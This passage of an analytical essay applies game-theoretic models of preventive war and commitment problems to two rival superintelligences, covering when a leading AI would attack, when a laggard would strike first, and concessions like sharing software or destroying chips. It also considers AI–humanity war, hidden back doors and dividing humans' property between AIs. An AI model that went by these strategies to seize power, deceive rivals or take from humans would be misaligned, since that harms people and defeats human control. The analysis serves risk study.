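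They also treat each duration as a bell curve. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack six and the defence three, the leader is almost certain to win. If the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence three, its chance is only about 0.003. (They do not name the unit, but days fit their other example.)

Both results are so extreme partly because the curves are very narrow, with standard deviations of one to three days. If the 35-day attack, the 21-day lag and the seven-day defence are averages, with standard deviations of three days for the attack and the lag and one for the defence, the attack has about a 5% chance of success. If the standard deviation of the attack time is instead 14 days, which seems modest for something nobody has ever done, the chance rises to about 31%. An estimate that reflects this uncertainty would rarely be close to 0 or 1 for a lead of a few weeks.

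Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that attack is probably quicker than defence, based on evidence from cybersecurity. If the attacker and the defender each have time to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. But this advantage may not last as both sides search harder. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) found that in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

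Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender independently find the same share of them. If each finds 1%, the attacker has on average about one flaw that the defender has missed. That average rises to 25 if each finds half, then falls to about one at 99% and a tenth at 99.9%. Two superintelligences might search thoroughly enough to reach the range where defence wins, but the laggard starts later. If the leader has found 99% of the flaws when the laggard has found half, the leader has about 50 that the laggard has missed.

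The evidence from cybersecurity is also less direct than it looks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including how much damage attacks do, how difficult they are and how stable the situation is. The Lag-Attack-Defense model depends on only one of these, the time each side takes. An attack could be easy and very damaging but still take longer to prepare than the defence against it. The same review says that defence has historically had the advantage in warfare generally.

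### When each side can choose

A real leader would not attack automatically, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let each system weigh the likely results. The leader attacks if its expected utility from attacking is higher than the value of leaving the laggard alone. If P is its estimate of the chance of victory, this means it attacks when

P > (value of peace − value of a failed attack) / (value of victory − value of a failed attack)

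Suppose the leader values victory at 1, peace at 0.6 and a failed attack at 0.5. It will attack if its chance of victory is above 0.2. If it values a failed attack at 0 instead, it needs a chance above 0.6. With a capability ratio of 1.6 and m = 1, its chance is 0.62, so it would expect to gain a lot by attacking in the first case but very little in the second. If a failed attack is no worse than peace, any chance of victory is enough.

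The laggard's choice is simpler than the leader's. If an attack beats its defence, the laggard is no worse off than if it had not defended itself, so it should build a defence even if it has only a small chance of finishing in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack and laggards will almost always defend, unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty.

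Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let either side attack, defend or ignore the other. The laggard's attack can beat a leader that defends itself only if the lag plus the attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. With a lag of 21 days and a 14-day attack, the leader's defence would have to take more than 35 days. A laggard that attacks also risks being attacked first, while it has no defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think the laggard will rarely attack unless it is very confident that the leader won't.

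They expect the leader to prefer attack to defence, because a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence. This seems too quick, since a failed attack might provoke retaliation that a purely defensive leader would never face. A superintelligence could also do both, with some of its copies working on defence and others preparing an attack. A leader that had already secured itself would have less reason to strike out of fear, although it would still have a motive to eliminate a rival.

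### Uncertainty about who leads, and more rivals

Two systems developed in secret might not know which of them started first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this uncertainty makes both less likely to attack. A system that may be behind is less likely to succeed if it attacks and more likely to be attacked first by its rival, so defence looks more valuable.

The argument works well for the slow attack in the earlier example. Suppose each system knows that the lag is 21 days but gives itself only a 50% chance of being ahead. Attack takes 35 days and defence seven, so a defence is ready in time even if the system is behind. Defending is therefore worth 0.6, the value of peace. Attacking is worth only 0.5 whatever the rival does. If the rival also attacks, the system has an equal chance of total victory and destruction. If the rival defends, the attack fails, which is also worth 0.5.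 By contrast, a system that knew it was ahead and expected its rival to attack would be sure of victory if it attacked.

Uncertainty about who leads encourages defence only if the side that is behind has a good chance of finishing its defence in time, which is much less likely when attacks are fast. If an attack takes 14 days, the system that is behind cannot finish its defence before an attacking leader wins. Defence therefore protects a system only when it is ahead, when it could have won by attacking. With the same values, attacking is the better choice even for a system that is equally likely to be ahead or behind.

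In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar effect among states. They model two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and use a logistic contest function, like Hirshleifer's difference formula, to calculate each state's chance of winning. They conjecture that a pause would be stable under more conditions if the states were less sure how far ahead or behind they were, but they have not yet added this uncertainty to the model.

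However, a state may be confident and wrong rather than uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that existing assessments of its capabilities are often far off. Two states might therefore go to war because each believes it has a good chance of winning. One of them might not know that its rival had already compromised its systems. Superintelligences would presumably be better at estimating each other's strength, but they would also be better at hiding their own.

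Uncertainty can also prevent a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that their advice to keep rivals uninformed conflicts with the usual view in political science that better information helps prevent war. That view assumes that rivals can bargain and keep their agreements, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model assumes that they can't. Secrecy about who leads might therefore be useful when rivals can't trust each other's promises, but harmful when they can.

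Having more rivals also favours defence. To become the only power, a leader has to beat each rival before that rival's defence is ready, and it has to divide its resources among the attacks, so each takes longer. If it had a 90% chance against each rival and the results were independent, it would have a 73% chance of beating three and a 35% chance of beating ten. It would also have more potential attackers to guard against, and a failed attack could bring sanctions from several parties instead of one. Defence gains more if the rivals have different weaknesses, because the leader can't reuse a plan.

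But a leader might not need to beat every rival. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that disabling a few key opponents might be very valuable in itself. If a third system is six months behind, the leader could attack the rival three weeks behind and deal with the third system later. Distant rivals therefore do little to protect a close rival unless they can retaliate on its behalf.

### What the model leaves out

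Whether the two sides fight depends most on whether they can bargain, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume they cannot. They defend this assumption by arguing that concessions would be pointless, since the leader would still gain from attacking after receiving them. They add that if capability grows at least linearly, the leader's chance of winning should stay constant or rise over time, so the laggard has no reason to expect better treatment later.

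That claim holds only for some contest functions. Suppose capability grows by the same amount every day from zero. On day 42 the leader is twice as capable as a laggard 21 days behind, but on day 210 it is only 1.11 times as capable. Over that period, the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.67 to 0.53 under the ratio formula with m = 1, but stays constant under the difference formula. The argument against bargaining therefore depends on which formula is used, a choice that doesn't arise in the simple model.

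Treating success as all or nothing can overstate or understate an attack's chances. In the 21-day case, the timing model makes a 14-day attack certain to succeed and a 35-day attack certain to fail. The ratio formula gives the leader the same chance with either attack, somewhere between 0 and 1. The timing model seems better for attacks that a single completed defence would stop, and the ratio formula for a long struggle in which both sides keep adding forces. A war between superintelligences might begin as the first kind of conflict and become the second if the opening attack failed.

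In the model, even a small lead can also produce total victory if the attack is quick enough. *Against racing to AGI*, which discusses states and other human competitors, suggests complete domination may require a much larger gap, such as having AI at capability level 30 when everyone else is at level 15. It cites the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, which even very capable AI might take a long time to build.

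Retaliation could make attacking unattractive even for a leader that would probably win. Suppose the threat of retaliation reduces the value of victory from 1 to 0.7 and the value of a failed attack from 0.5 to 0.1, while peace is still worth 0.6. The minimum chance of victory that would justify an attack then rises from 0.2 to 0.83. With m = 1, a leader that is eight times as capable would still attack, but one that is 1.6 times as capable would not.

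Writers on conflict between states disagree about whether states could still retaliate once superintelligence exists. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a credible threat of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike, but that no such threat exists in the race to build human-level AI because the winner would dominate the loser completely. Complete dominance is a much less safe assumption when the second system is only weeks behind and already very capable. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's view that states could protect a nuclear deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank analysis, reaches a similar conclusion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions how much intelligence a decisive advantage requires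 and whether retaliation would be possible.

A superintelligence can copy itself to survive an attack, which no government can do. If the laggard had 100 copies in different places and an attack had an independent 99% chance of disabling each one, the attack would disable all of them only 37% of the time. But identical copies probably share weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may work on all. A surviving copy would also need enough computing power to do anything useful, and it would fall further behind while it rebuilt. Dispersal therefore protects the laggard best if its copies differ and the survivors can still do the leader serious harm.

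## Why a fair split can fail when power shifts quickly

Terms that match today's odds of winning a war may not match next week's, whichever formula best turns capability into a chance of winning. Suppose the leader would win a war today with probability 0.60, and both systems know that its chance will rise to 0.95 over the next two weeks and then stay there. The size of this shift is a contestable assumption. For two systems that double in capability every week, Hirshleifer's difference formula gave a shift nearly as large, but his ratio formula gave none.

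If war destroys 20% of the prize, fighting today is worth 0.48 to the leader and 0.32 to the laggard, so both would rather split the prize 60–40. Two weeks later, fighting is worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 to the leader, more than the 0.60 it agreed to, and the laggard can foresee this before it agrees to anything.

Changing the split doesn't help. The leader needs at least 0.76 or it will prefer war in two weeks, and the laggard needs at least 0.32 or it will prefer war now. These minimums add up to 1.08, but the prize is worth only 1. Many splits would still leave both better off than a war today, but the leader cannot bind itself to any of them.

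### The declining side's choice

Fearon turned this problem into a condition for preventive war. In his model, the prize yields a benefit worth 1 in each period. A benefit that arrives one period later is worth δ times as much, so δ measures patience, and the whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − δ). In each period the rising side, here the leader, claims a share. The laggard accepts or goes to war, and the winner of a war controls the entire prize from then on. The leader's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and p₂ after that, and fighting reduces the laggard's payoff by a fixed amount c.

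It is easiest to work backwards. From the second period onwards, the laggard could get (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c by fighting. The leader has no reason to leave it more than that, so it claims the share

x₂ = p₂ + c(1 − δ)

in every period, which makes the laggard just willing to accept.

In the first period the laggard is still fairly strong, and the leader would like to buy it off. But the leader can hand over no more than the whole of that period's benefits, which are worth 1. The best peace the laggard can hope for is therefore worth

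1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ)

while an immediate attack is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c. Substituting for x₂ and simplifying shows that the laggard does better by attacking whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side is roughly the increase in the leader's chance of winning. The right side is the laggard's cost of fighting multiplied by (1 − δ)², which is very small if the rivals are patient.

Suppose each period lasts two weeks and both systems discount the future by 5% a year. Then δ is about 0.998, and the whole stream is worth 500 periods of benefits. If war does the laggard harm equal to 20 periods of benefits, the left side is 0.998 × 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.348 and the right side is 20 × 0.002² = 0.00008. Attacking is then worth 180 periods of benefits to the laggard, while the best peace the leader can offer is worth about 6. The laggard expects to win 200 periods of benefits before subtracting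 the harm from war, so it attacks unless that harm is nearly as large.

### The peace the laggard wants to avoid

Nobody attacks the laggard in the later periods of this example. The leader takes 99% of the prize, and the laggard accepts this because a war with a 5% chance of victory would be worse. In Fearon's account, the declining side strikes to avoid this kind of settlement. Older explanations held that it strikes because it fears a later attack. Fearon thought these explanations were incomplete, because war would still be wasteful later and the stronger side would have better options than starting one.

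He gives the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States. In his reading, the United States fought to stop Iraq from gaining so much control over oil that it could dictate terms to oil-dependent countries.

Germany and Austria-Hungary faced a similar prospect in 1914. Russia's army was growing, and a stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans, which Austria-Hungary feared would threaten its internal stability. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He doubts this logic alone caused the First World War, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the prospect of a stronger Russia did make them more willing to risk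 war.

Fearon also notes that the laggard has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept worse terms, the leader would gain no bargaining power from its growth, and the laggard would have no reason to attack in the first period. But the threat is very unattractive to carry out. If fighting destroys 20% of the prize and the weakened laggard has a 5% chance of winning, fighting is worth only 4% of the prize to it, so it will accept any larger share.

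### When no deal can hold

Powell found a more general condition that doesn't depend on how the two sides bargain. It assumes that neither side can credibly promise to keep less than it could get by force. So the most the leader can offer the laggard is all of today's benefits, plus whatever future benefits exceed what the leader could then secure by fighting. If that is less than the laggard can secure by fighting now, the laggard attacks.

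In symbols, let M₁(t) be what the leader can secure by fighting at time t, let M₂(t) be the same for the laggard, and let B be the value of the whole prize from now on. War follows when

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Bargaining breaks down when the amount the leader can get by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the surplus from peace. That surplus is everything the two superintelligences would save by not fighting.

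Powell then applies this to a war that destroys a fraction d of the prize and a leader whose chance of winning rises once, by Δ. The value of fighting rises by Δ(1 − d) for the leader, and the surplus from peace is d. For very patient rivals, the condition for war becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d

In the running example Δ is 0.35. With d at 0.2, the left side is 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28, which exceeds 0.2, so the laggard strikes. The war leaves the leader with an expected 0.48, whereas peace would have given it at least 0.76. The leader would have given the laggard some of the difference to avoid war, but the laggard could not have believed a promise to do so.

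If war destroys 30% of the prize, the left side is 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245, which is less than 0.3, so a deal can hold. Fighting is then worth 0.28 to the laggard today and 0.665 to the leader in two weeks. Any fixed split that gives the leader between 0.665 and 0.72 satisfies both sides now and later. This narrow range exists because the war would be more destructive.

A fair split can fail largely because the leader can hand over only so much today. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, calls this limit a kind of liquidity constraint. He finds the same constraint in models of coups, where the poor have come to power and want to stop the rich from overthrowing them. The poor can cut this year's taxes to zero, but everyone knows they will raise taxes again once the rich can no longer mount a coup. If a year without taxes isn't worth enough to the rich, they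 mount a coup while they still can.

Powell mentions capital markets and foreign aid as ways for a government to offer more today, but two superintelligences competing for everything within reach have nobody to borrow from. The leader could offer more today only by handing over something valuable that it could never take back.

Powell also raises a doubt about his own mechanism. The shift must be very large to exceed the entire surplus from peace, and a side that expects to lose ground can usually limit the shift, for example by spending more on arms. A laggard could do the same by moving computing power from research to defence. If this kept the leader's chance from rising above 0.80, Δ would be 0.20, and with d at 0.2 the left side would be only 0.16. But the laggard would then improve more slowly, so it might only postpone the shift. How long it could keep this up would depend on how many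 fewer resources defence needs than attack.

### Who sets the terms afterwards

An agreed split can remove the leader's reason to start a war without stopping it from taking more later. With d at 0.3, the laggard might agree to a 69–31 split. Two weeks later, the leader would have no reason to start a war over it, since fighting would be worth only 0.665, less than the 0.69 it already has. But if the leader seized another 20% of the prize and left the laggard to decide whether to fight, the laggard would give way, because the remaining 0.11 is more than the 0.035 it could expect from war.

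Powell's two-week calculation results in peace at d = 0.3 because, in his application, the declining side makes the offers. After the shift, the laggard offers the leader exactly what it could expect from fighting and keeps the entire gain from avoiding war. In Fearon's model the rising side makes the offers, so the leader keeps that gain. This is the most important difference between the two models. The table shows what the laggard can expect in each case, ignoring the benefits of the first two weeks, which are tiny for patient rivals.

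| The laggard's options | War destroys 20% | War destroys 30% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strike now | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Wait, then keep all the savings from peace | 0.24 | 0.335 |
| Wait, then share the savings equally | 0.14 | 0.185 |
| Wait, then get none of the savings | 0.04 | 0.035 |

Waiting beats striking in only one of the six cases.

If the laggard will keep a share s of the savings, a patient laggard strikes when the shift in power, Δ, exceeds s × d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If the laggard will keep everything, s is 1 and the threshold is d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 when war destroys 20% of the prize. With equal shares, the threshold is half that. If the leader will take everything, the threshold is zero, so any lasting shift is enough. If the rivals discount by 5% a year, that last threshold is slightly above zero, but a shift of 0.002 over two weeks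 would exceed it.

The same formula gives how destructive a war would have to be to prevent a strike in the running example. If the laggard will keep all the savings, the war must destroy at least 26% of the prize. If the two will share the savings equally, it must destroy at least 41%. If the leader will keep all the savings, the laggard strikes no matter how destructive the war would be, as long as it expects some of the prize to be left.

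A laggard with a 5% chance of victory is unlikely to be the one making take-it-or-leave-it offers. The leader would be growing faster, or at least from a higher base, and could change the situation before the laggard replied. The leader might share some of the savings to get a quick agreement, or because the laggard could do it lasting harm. Still, the bottom half of the table looks more realistic than the top, so the condition Δ(1 − d) > d probably understates the danger. No way of bargaining can keep the peace if that condition holds, and peace is possible but not guaranteed if it doesn't.

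### Renegotiating a million times a day

One objection is that two weeks is a long time for a superintelligence, so the two systems could renegotiate before power shifts much. If they can rewrite their agreement a million times a day, the leader's chance of winning rises by only 0.000000025 between versions, far below the threshold of 0.25. It seems that each new agreement could adjust the split slightly, and neither side would ever face a shift worth fighting over.

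*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) gives the objection its best support. It models two states that bargain over territory, where the territory each state holds determines its chance of winning a later war. A concession therefore makes the other side stronger, which leads to further demands. Even so, the losing side in the model never chooses to fight rather than concede, provided that small changes in territory cause only small changes in the odds of winning.

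The gaining state uses what the economist Thomas Schelling called salami tactics, taking a little territory at a time. Each demand is just small enough that the other state would rather concede and keep its remaining territory in peace for another period. If extra territory does little to improve a state's chances in a war, the demands stop at a stable division, but if it helps a lot, the weaker state may lose almost all its territory without any fighting.

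War becomes possible if the odds of winning jump, for example when one side gains a mountain pass. In Fearon's model, even a small jump can lead very patient states to war, because a fixed loss from war is negligible compared with an almost endless stream of benefits. Powell shows that if war instead destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to guarantee a war, which is the same threshold as before.

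But power shifts in this model only because one state gives something to the other, so the odds stop changing if the states agree to end the transfers. The leader in a fast takeoff grows stronger by improving itself, and will continue to do so whatever the laggard concedes. The territorial model would fit better if the leader's growth depended on chips or electricity that the laggard handed over bit by bit, since the laggard could then slow the shift by refusing.

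When growth comes from within, slicing time more finely achieves nothing. Suppose again that war destroys 20% of the prize and that the laggard will keep all the savings from peace. However many agreements the two sign in the meantime, the leader will insist on at least 0.76 of everything that remains after two weeks. Before then, the leader could hand over the whole prize, but two weeks' use of it is worth only 0.002 of the total. The most the laggard can get from peace is therefore

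0.002 + 0.998 × 0.24 ≈ 0.242

and a strike today is worth 0.32. The number of agreements doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation.

If the leader sets the terms, more frequent agreements don't help. Halving the time between agreements halves the power the laggard loses in each interval, but it also halves the benefits the leader can hand over in that interval to compensate. The loss is more than a hundred times the greatest possible compensation, whether the two negotiate once a fortnight or a million times a day.

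Testing each step of a shift separately therefore gives the wrong answer. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, analysed shifts over any number of periods and found that war follows under a wider range of conditions than earlier models had shown. A slow shift can still cause a preventive war if it persists. Krainin was writing about states, and wanted to connect the bargaining theory of war with power transition theory, which studies how rising states catch up with dominant ones over long periods.

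Whether a fair split can prevent a strike depends on the size of the total shift in power, compared with how much of the prize can change hands before the shift is complete. For the laggard to be no worse off than if it had struck, it would need the entire prize for about two years and three months, and then 0.24 of it forever. If the leader will keep the savings from peace, the laggard would need the entire prize for about seven years. A government facing a rival's gradual rise over several decades might manage a similar arrangement, but a leader whose takeoff will be over in two weeks can't.

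Krainin also found that a shift may cause war only after a delay. Suppose the leader's chance of winning will stay at 0.60 for four weeks before it starts to climb. The laggard loses nothing by waiting those four weeks, and it collects its share of the benefits in the meantime. Its best time to strike is just before the climb begins, so four peaceful weeks would be poor evidence that the arrangement was stable.

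The opportunity to strike can also pass quickly. If the leader's chance of winning rises by 0.025 a day from the start, a strike is worth 0.32 to the laggard at first, 0.30 a day later and 0.24 after four days. A laggard that expects to keep all the savings from peace has no reason to attack after those four days, even if the shift lasts two weeks. One that expects to keep none of the savings has a reason to attack until the shift is almost complete.

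Fast thinking could also make the systems less patient. The factor of 0.998 assumes that they discount by calendar time. If the laggard thought a thousand times as fast as a person and discounted by 5% for each year of its own experience, it would experience 38 years in two weeks. Benefits at the end of the two weeks would be worth only 0.15 times as much to it as the same benefits now. The leader could then easily persuade it not to strike by offering it what was available in the meantime. At 30 times human speed, the starting assumption in Forethought's simulation, two weeks would feel like about 14 months, and the laggard would still strike.

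Discounting probably wouldn't work like this, though. A system that wants energy and matter for what it can build with them gets no more out of a fortnight's supply by thinking faster. Most of what it wants lies in the long future that the winner will control, so it has good reason to be very patient.

### Sudden jumps in capability

Goldstein argues that power shifts are especially likely to cause war between AI systems and humanity. He gives several reasons why AI would keep gaining power. Researchers have found that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and companies have a financial incentive to keep supplying both. As models grow, they sometimes suddenly acquire abilities that smaller models showed almost no sign of. AI systems that help improve AI could also keep accelerating their own progress.

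He thinks the speed of a shift matters as well as its size. Drawing on Levy's work on states, he notes that leaders treat a rapid shift as a sign of how far ahead the rival will end up. It also leaves them less time to build their own strength, find allies or come to terms. His examples of discontinuous shifts, also from Levy, include Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904 and Czechoslovakia's sale of arms to Egypt in 1955.

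Goldstein concludes that sudden jumps in power may be among the most dangerous shifts, and he cites Fearon's territorial model for the view that rational rivals may be able to bargain their way through continuous ones. The model supports that view less than he suggests, because it requires the odds of winning to change smoothly with territory rather than with time. When one side's growth is automatic, a smooth rise over two weeks is about as dangerous as a jump of the same size at the end of the two weeks.

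Only part of his argument carries over to two AIs. Humanity's abilities change slowly, so almost any improvement in AI shifts power towards the AI. But two superintelligences both improve, so under the ratio formula power shifts between them only if they grow at different rates.

The leader makes each jump first, and a laggard on the same path makes it 21 days later. The resulting shift in power is temporary, but it is still dangerous. Suppose a jump raises the leader's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.95 for three weeks, after which it falls back to 0.60. With d at 0.2, fighting at the peak is worth 0.76 to the leader. Once the laggard has caught up, it will insist on at least 0.32, which leaves the leader at most 0.68, less than it could expect from fighting at the peak.

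So the leader attacks while it is ahead, because it is now the side about to decline. The laggard can foresee this, so it has even more reason to attack before the jump, when it still has a 40% chance of winning. But a temporary jump need not lead to war. If war destroys 30% of the prize, the leader would get 0.665 of the prize by fighting at the peak and could get as much as 0.72 by waiting.

These calculations assume that both systems know what is coming. The sudden abilities Goldstein has in mind are hard to predict, and the laggard can't strike to prevent a jump that nobody expects. By the time it learns of one, it has missed its best chance to strike. If a system understood its own design well enough to predict its next jump, its rival could plan for it more easily but would also have more to fear in advance.

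Some bargains would themselves shift power. Goldstein's example is an AI's right to improve itself. He sees no obvious compromise between AIs and humans on this, because allowing limited self-improvement also allows a limited shift in power. Two superintelligences might tolerate a limited shift. If war would destroy 20% of the prize and the laggard could count on getting everything that peace preserved, the leader's chance of winning could rise from 0.60 to 0.85 before the laggard did better by striking. If the laggard could count on only half of what peace preserved, the limit would be 0.725.

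## Making a promise believable by giving up power

If the leader's word alone is worthless, the leader can try to give up some of the power that would let it break its word. How much it has to give up depends on what it promises.

### What counts as a fair share

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay about states, describes a settlement roughly proportional to each side's military strength. In the running example, the leader would win a war with probability 0.60 today and 0.95 in two weeks, so a split by strength would be 60–40 if measured today and 95–5 if measured in two weeks, while an equal split would not depend on strength.

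War destroys 20% of the prize, so the laggard can get 0.32 by fighting today, and the leader can get 0.76 by fighting in two weeks. The table compares each split with these figures.

| Basis of the split | Leader | Laggard | Better than war for the laggard today? | Better than war for the leader in two weeks? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| Present strength | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes | No |
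| Later strength | 0.95 | 0.05 | No | Yes |

The laggard would fight to avoid the only split that the leader would later leave alone. Averaging their present and later strength gives a 77.5–22.5 split, which satisfies the leader but still not the laggard.

Each of the three has some merit. Equal shares seem right if one system started a few weeks earlier by luck. A leader might argue for 95–5 because it will soon be that much stronger, but it will reach that strength only if the laggard lets it. Present strength is the most natural basis for a deal, since it is what both sides would fight with if talks failed now.

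Suppose the leader promises a 60–40 split. It has no reason to start a war as long as its chance of winning is at most 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. But at 0.75 the laggard could get only 0.20 by fighting, so the leader could take half of the laggard's share without provoking a war. If the laggard expects this, it will wait only if the leader's chance stays at 0.60. The laggard could defend its full 0.40 by force only if the leader's chance fell to 0.50.

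### Handing over sources of power

Fearon pointed out that a rising state can gain by giving away the sources of its new strength, because this may save it from attack. He saw the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When one state gained territory, its rivals expected gains of their own, and they had less reason to attack if they got them.

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) gives the example of Russia's victories over Turkey in 1769, which alarmed Austria. Russia looked for ways to compensate Austria, and the partition of Poland in 1772 restored the balance between them with Polish territory. Two superintelligences might also find it easiest to compensate each other with things that belong to third parties, such as humans.

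The leader could most obviously give up computing power. Suppose that the two systems have equal numbers of chips, that strength in a fight is chips multiplied by software quality, and that the odds of winning equal the ratio of strengths. The leader's odds rise from 1.5 to 1 today to 19 to 1 in two weeks, so its software advantage must grow by a factor of about 12.7. To cancel that gain, the leader would have to give the laggard about 85% of its own chips.

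If the leader gave them all today, before its software had pulled ahead, the laggard's chance of winning would jump from 0.40 to 0.89. The laggard would then be the one that couldn't make a believable promise. Chadefaux notes that between states, too large a concession likewise shifts the commitment problem to the other side. The leader would do better to hand over just enough each day to offset that day's growth, starting with about 9% of its chips.

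Two weeks is very little time to move that much hardware. The leader could give the laggard remote control of its data centres almost at once, but the leader would still control the buildings and the electricity, and might have left itself a hidden way back in.

Software is much easier to transfer. If the leader gave the laggard a copy of its software today, each would have a 0.50 chance of winning. An equal split would then give the leader 0.50, slightly more than the 0.48 it can expect from a war today. Unlike a state that cedes territory, the leader would also keep what it gives away and be no weaker against anyone else.

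Giving the laggard the leader's software looks like the best of the transfers. The laggard could test the software quickly, but it might miss a back door planted by a more capable rival. It also couldn't easily tell whether the leader had held back its newest discoveries. The laggard might even pull ahead by combining the software with its own secrets. Both would therefore have to share, and keep sharing for as long as either was improving.

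### Agreeing to limit future power

Chadefaux asked why states would ever fight over a coming shift in power when they could bargain over the shift itself. In his model, two states divide a territory and a stock of military resources in each of two periods. A state's share of the resources after the first period determines its chance of winning a war in the second. Each offer therefore divides both the territory and the resources. If both states know everything relevant, they never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

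The proof relies on the fact that a state can always offer to leave the resources as they are and divide the territory by present strength. Its rival will be no weaker next period, so the rival has no reason to fight now, and the state making the offer avoids the cost of war. In the running example, the leader would stay at 0.60 and the two would split the prize 60–40. The leader would give up the chance to take almost everything in two weeks, but the laggard would attack before then, so the leader's real alternative is the 0.48 it could expect from war.

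The result depends on the division of power staying as agreed. Resources in Chadefaux's model don't grow by themselves, but a self-improving leader's software does. To keep to the agreed division, the leader would have to stop improving, keep giving away its gains, or destroy some of its other resources to offset them.

States have sometimes given up power by destroying weapons. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of five powers, the signatories destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. A leader could also destroy chips, which would be easier to check than a transfer. But to stay at 0.60 in the example, it would have to destroy about 92% of its chips, or 46% of all the chips the two systems own. If computing power were all that was at stake, this would waste more than twice as much as the war.

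A fleet also takes years to build, so the signatories had time to notice cheating. The European Coal and Steel Community, which France, Germany and several neighbours joined in 1951, relied on the same kind of delay. Its High Authority could fine members but could not force them to obey. Chadefaux argues that its monitoring still helped, because it would have given early warning of rearmament without holding back Germany's economy. Early warning is much less useful against a rival that can double its capability in a week.

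The political scientists Debs and Monteiro, whose work appears in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, conclude that if a rival can fully observe a military investment that will add to military strength only later, it can deter the investment and prevent the power shift. War therefore requires some uncertainty about the shift. A leader's research takes place inside its own computers and may produce results within days, so the laggard might neither see it nor have time to respond.

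Chadefaux also says such bargains can fail even between states, partly because states cannot hand over some sources of power, such as morale, experience and knowledge. He answers that these matter mostly in combination with material things. If power equals M^a × I^(1−a), where M is material strength and I is everything intangible, a state can offset any advantage it has in I by giving up enough M.

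If the leader's advantage is in software, it might have to give up an enormous amount of hardware to offset it. Suppose its software becomes eight times as good as the laggard's. If a is 1/2, cutting its chips to 1/8 of what it had restores the balance. If a is 1/4, it has to cut them to 1/512. The more a war depends on intelligence, the less the leader can reassure its rival by giving up hardware.

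Bargains also become harder when the rivals want something that is a source of power. Chadefaux shows that war can then occur if one side cares more about the future than the other. A rising state that wants its benefits now won't make the large early concession that its more patient rival needs. Rival superintelligences would want computing power and could use it against each other, so the problem could apply to them, although two systems with long-term goals would probably both be patient.

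In Chadefaux's example, a state that gives up power to reassure one neighbour gets worse terms from another, so it is sometimes better off fighting the first. A leading AI would face the same problem if it gave up chips to reassure its closest rival while a third AI was a few months behind.

Finally, a state's next leader may ignore the deal. In 1930 an assassin tried to kill Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed another naval agreement, which many in the army and on the right regarded as treason. A superintelligence faces no elections or coups, but it may replace itself with an improved version every few days, and the laggard has to trust every new version to keep the deal.

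### Conceding in small steps

In Fearon's model of bargaining over territory, small enough transfers never lead to war, which seems to offer a way to avoid the danger of conceding too much. The more patient the states are, the smaller each transfer becomes.

A sudden jump in the odds can still ruin this, and Powell shows that how large the jump must be depends on who sets the terms. If the side giving ground sets them, it keeps everything that peace saves, which offsets part of its loss, so with d at 0.2 the jump has to exceed 0.25 to make war certain. If the side demanding more sets them, the side giving ground keeps none of those savings, and very patient rivals will fight over a jump of any size.

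Chips come in small enough units, but a copy of the leader's software is one large piece. Handing it over today would lower the leader's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.50, while handing it over in two weeks would lower that chance from 0.95 to 0.50. By then, the leader could get 0.76 by fighting and at most 0.60 after sharing, so it would rather fight.

The leader could avoid the jump by releasing old versions in order. It might start with the software it was running 20 days ago, then release a slightly newer version every hour. If capability doubles every week, each day's worth of progress makes the laggard only about 10% more capable. The two could stop at any point if something went wrong, and neither would have to trust the other with much at once.

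Small steps narrow the lead only if the leader releases progress faster than it makes new progress. If it releases one day of progress every day but also makes another day of progress, it stays exactly as far ahead.

A peaceful series of concessions can also end in an unfair split. Fearon found that if extra territory improves a state's odds of winning a war enough, even a stable division can be fragile, since a tiny change may lead to the weaker side being nearly eliminated. Computing power may work the same way, because a superintelligence that gains more of it can improve faster.

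### Slowing down

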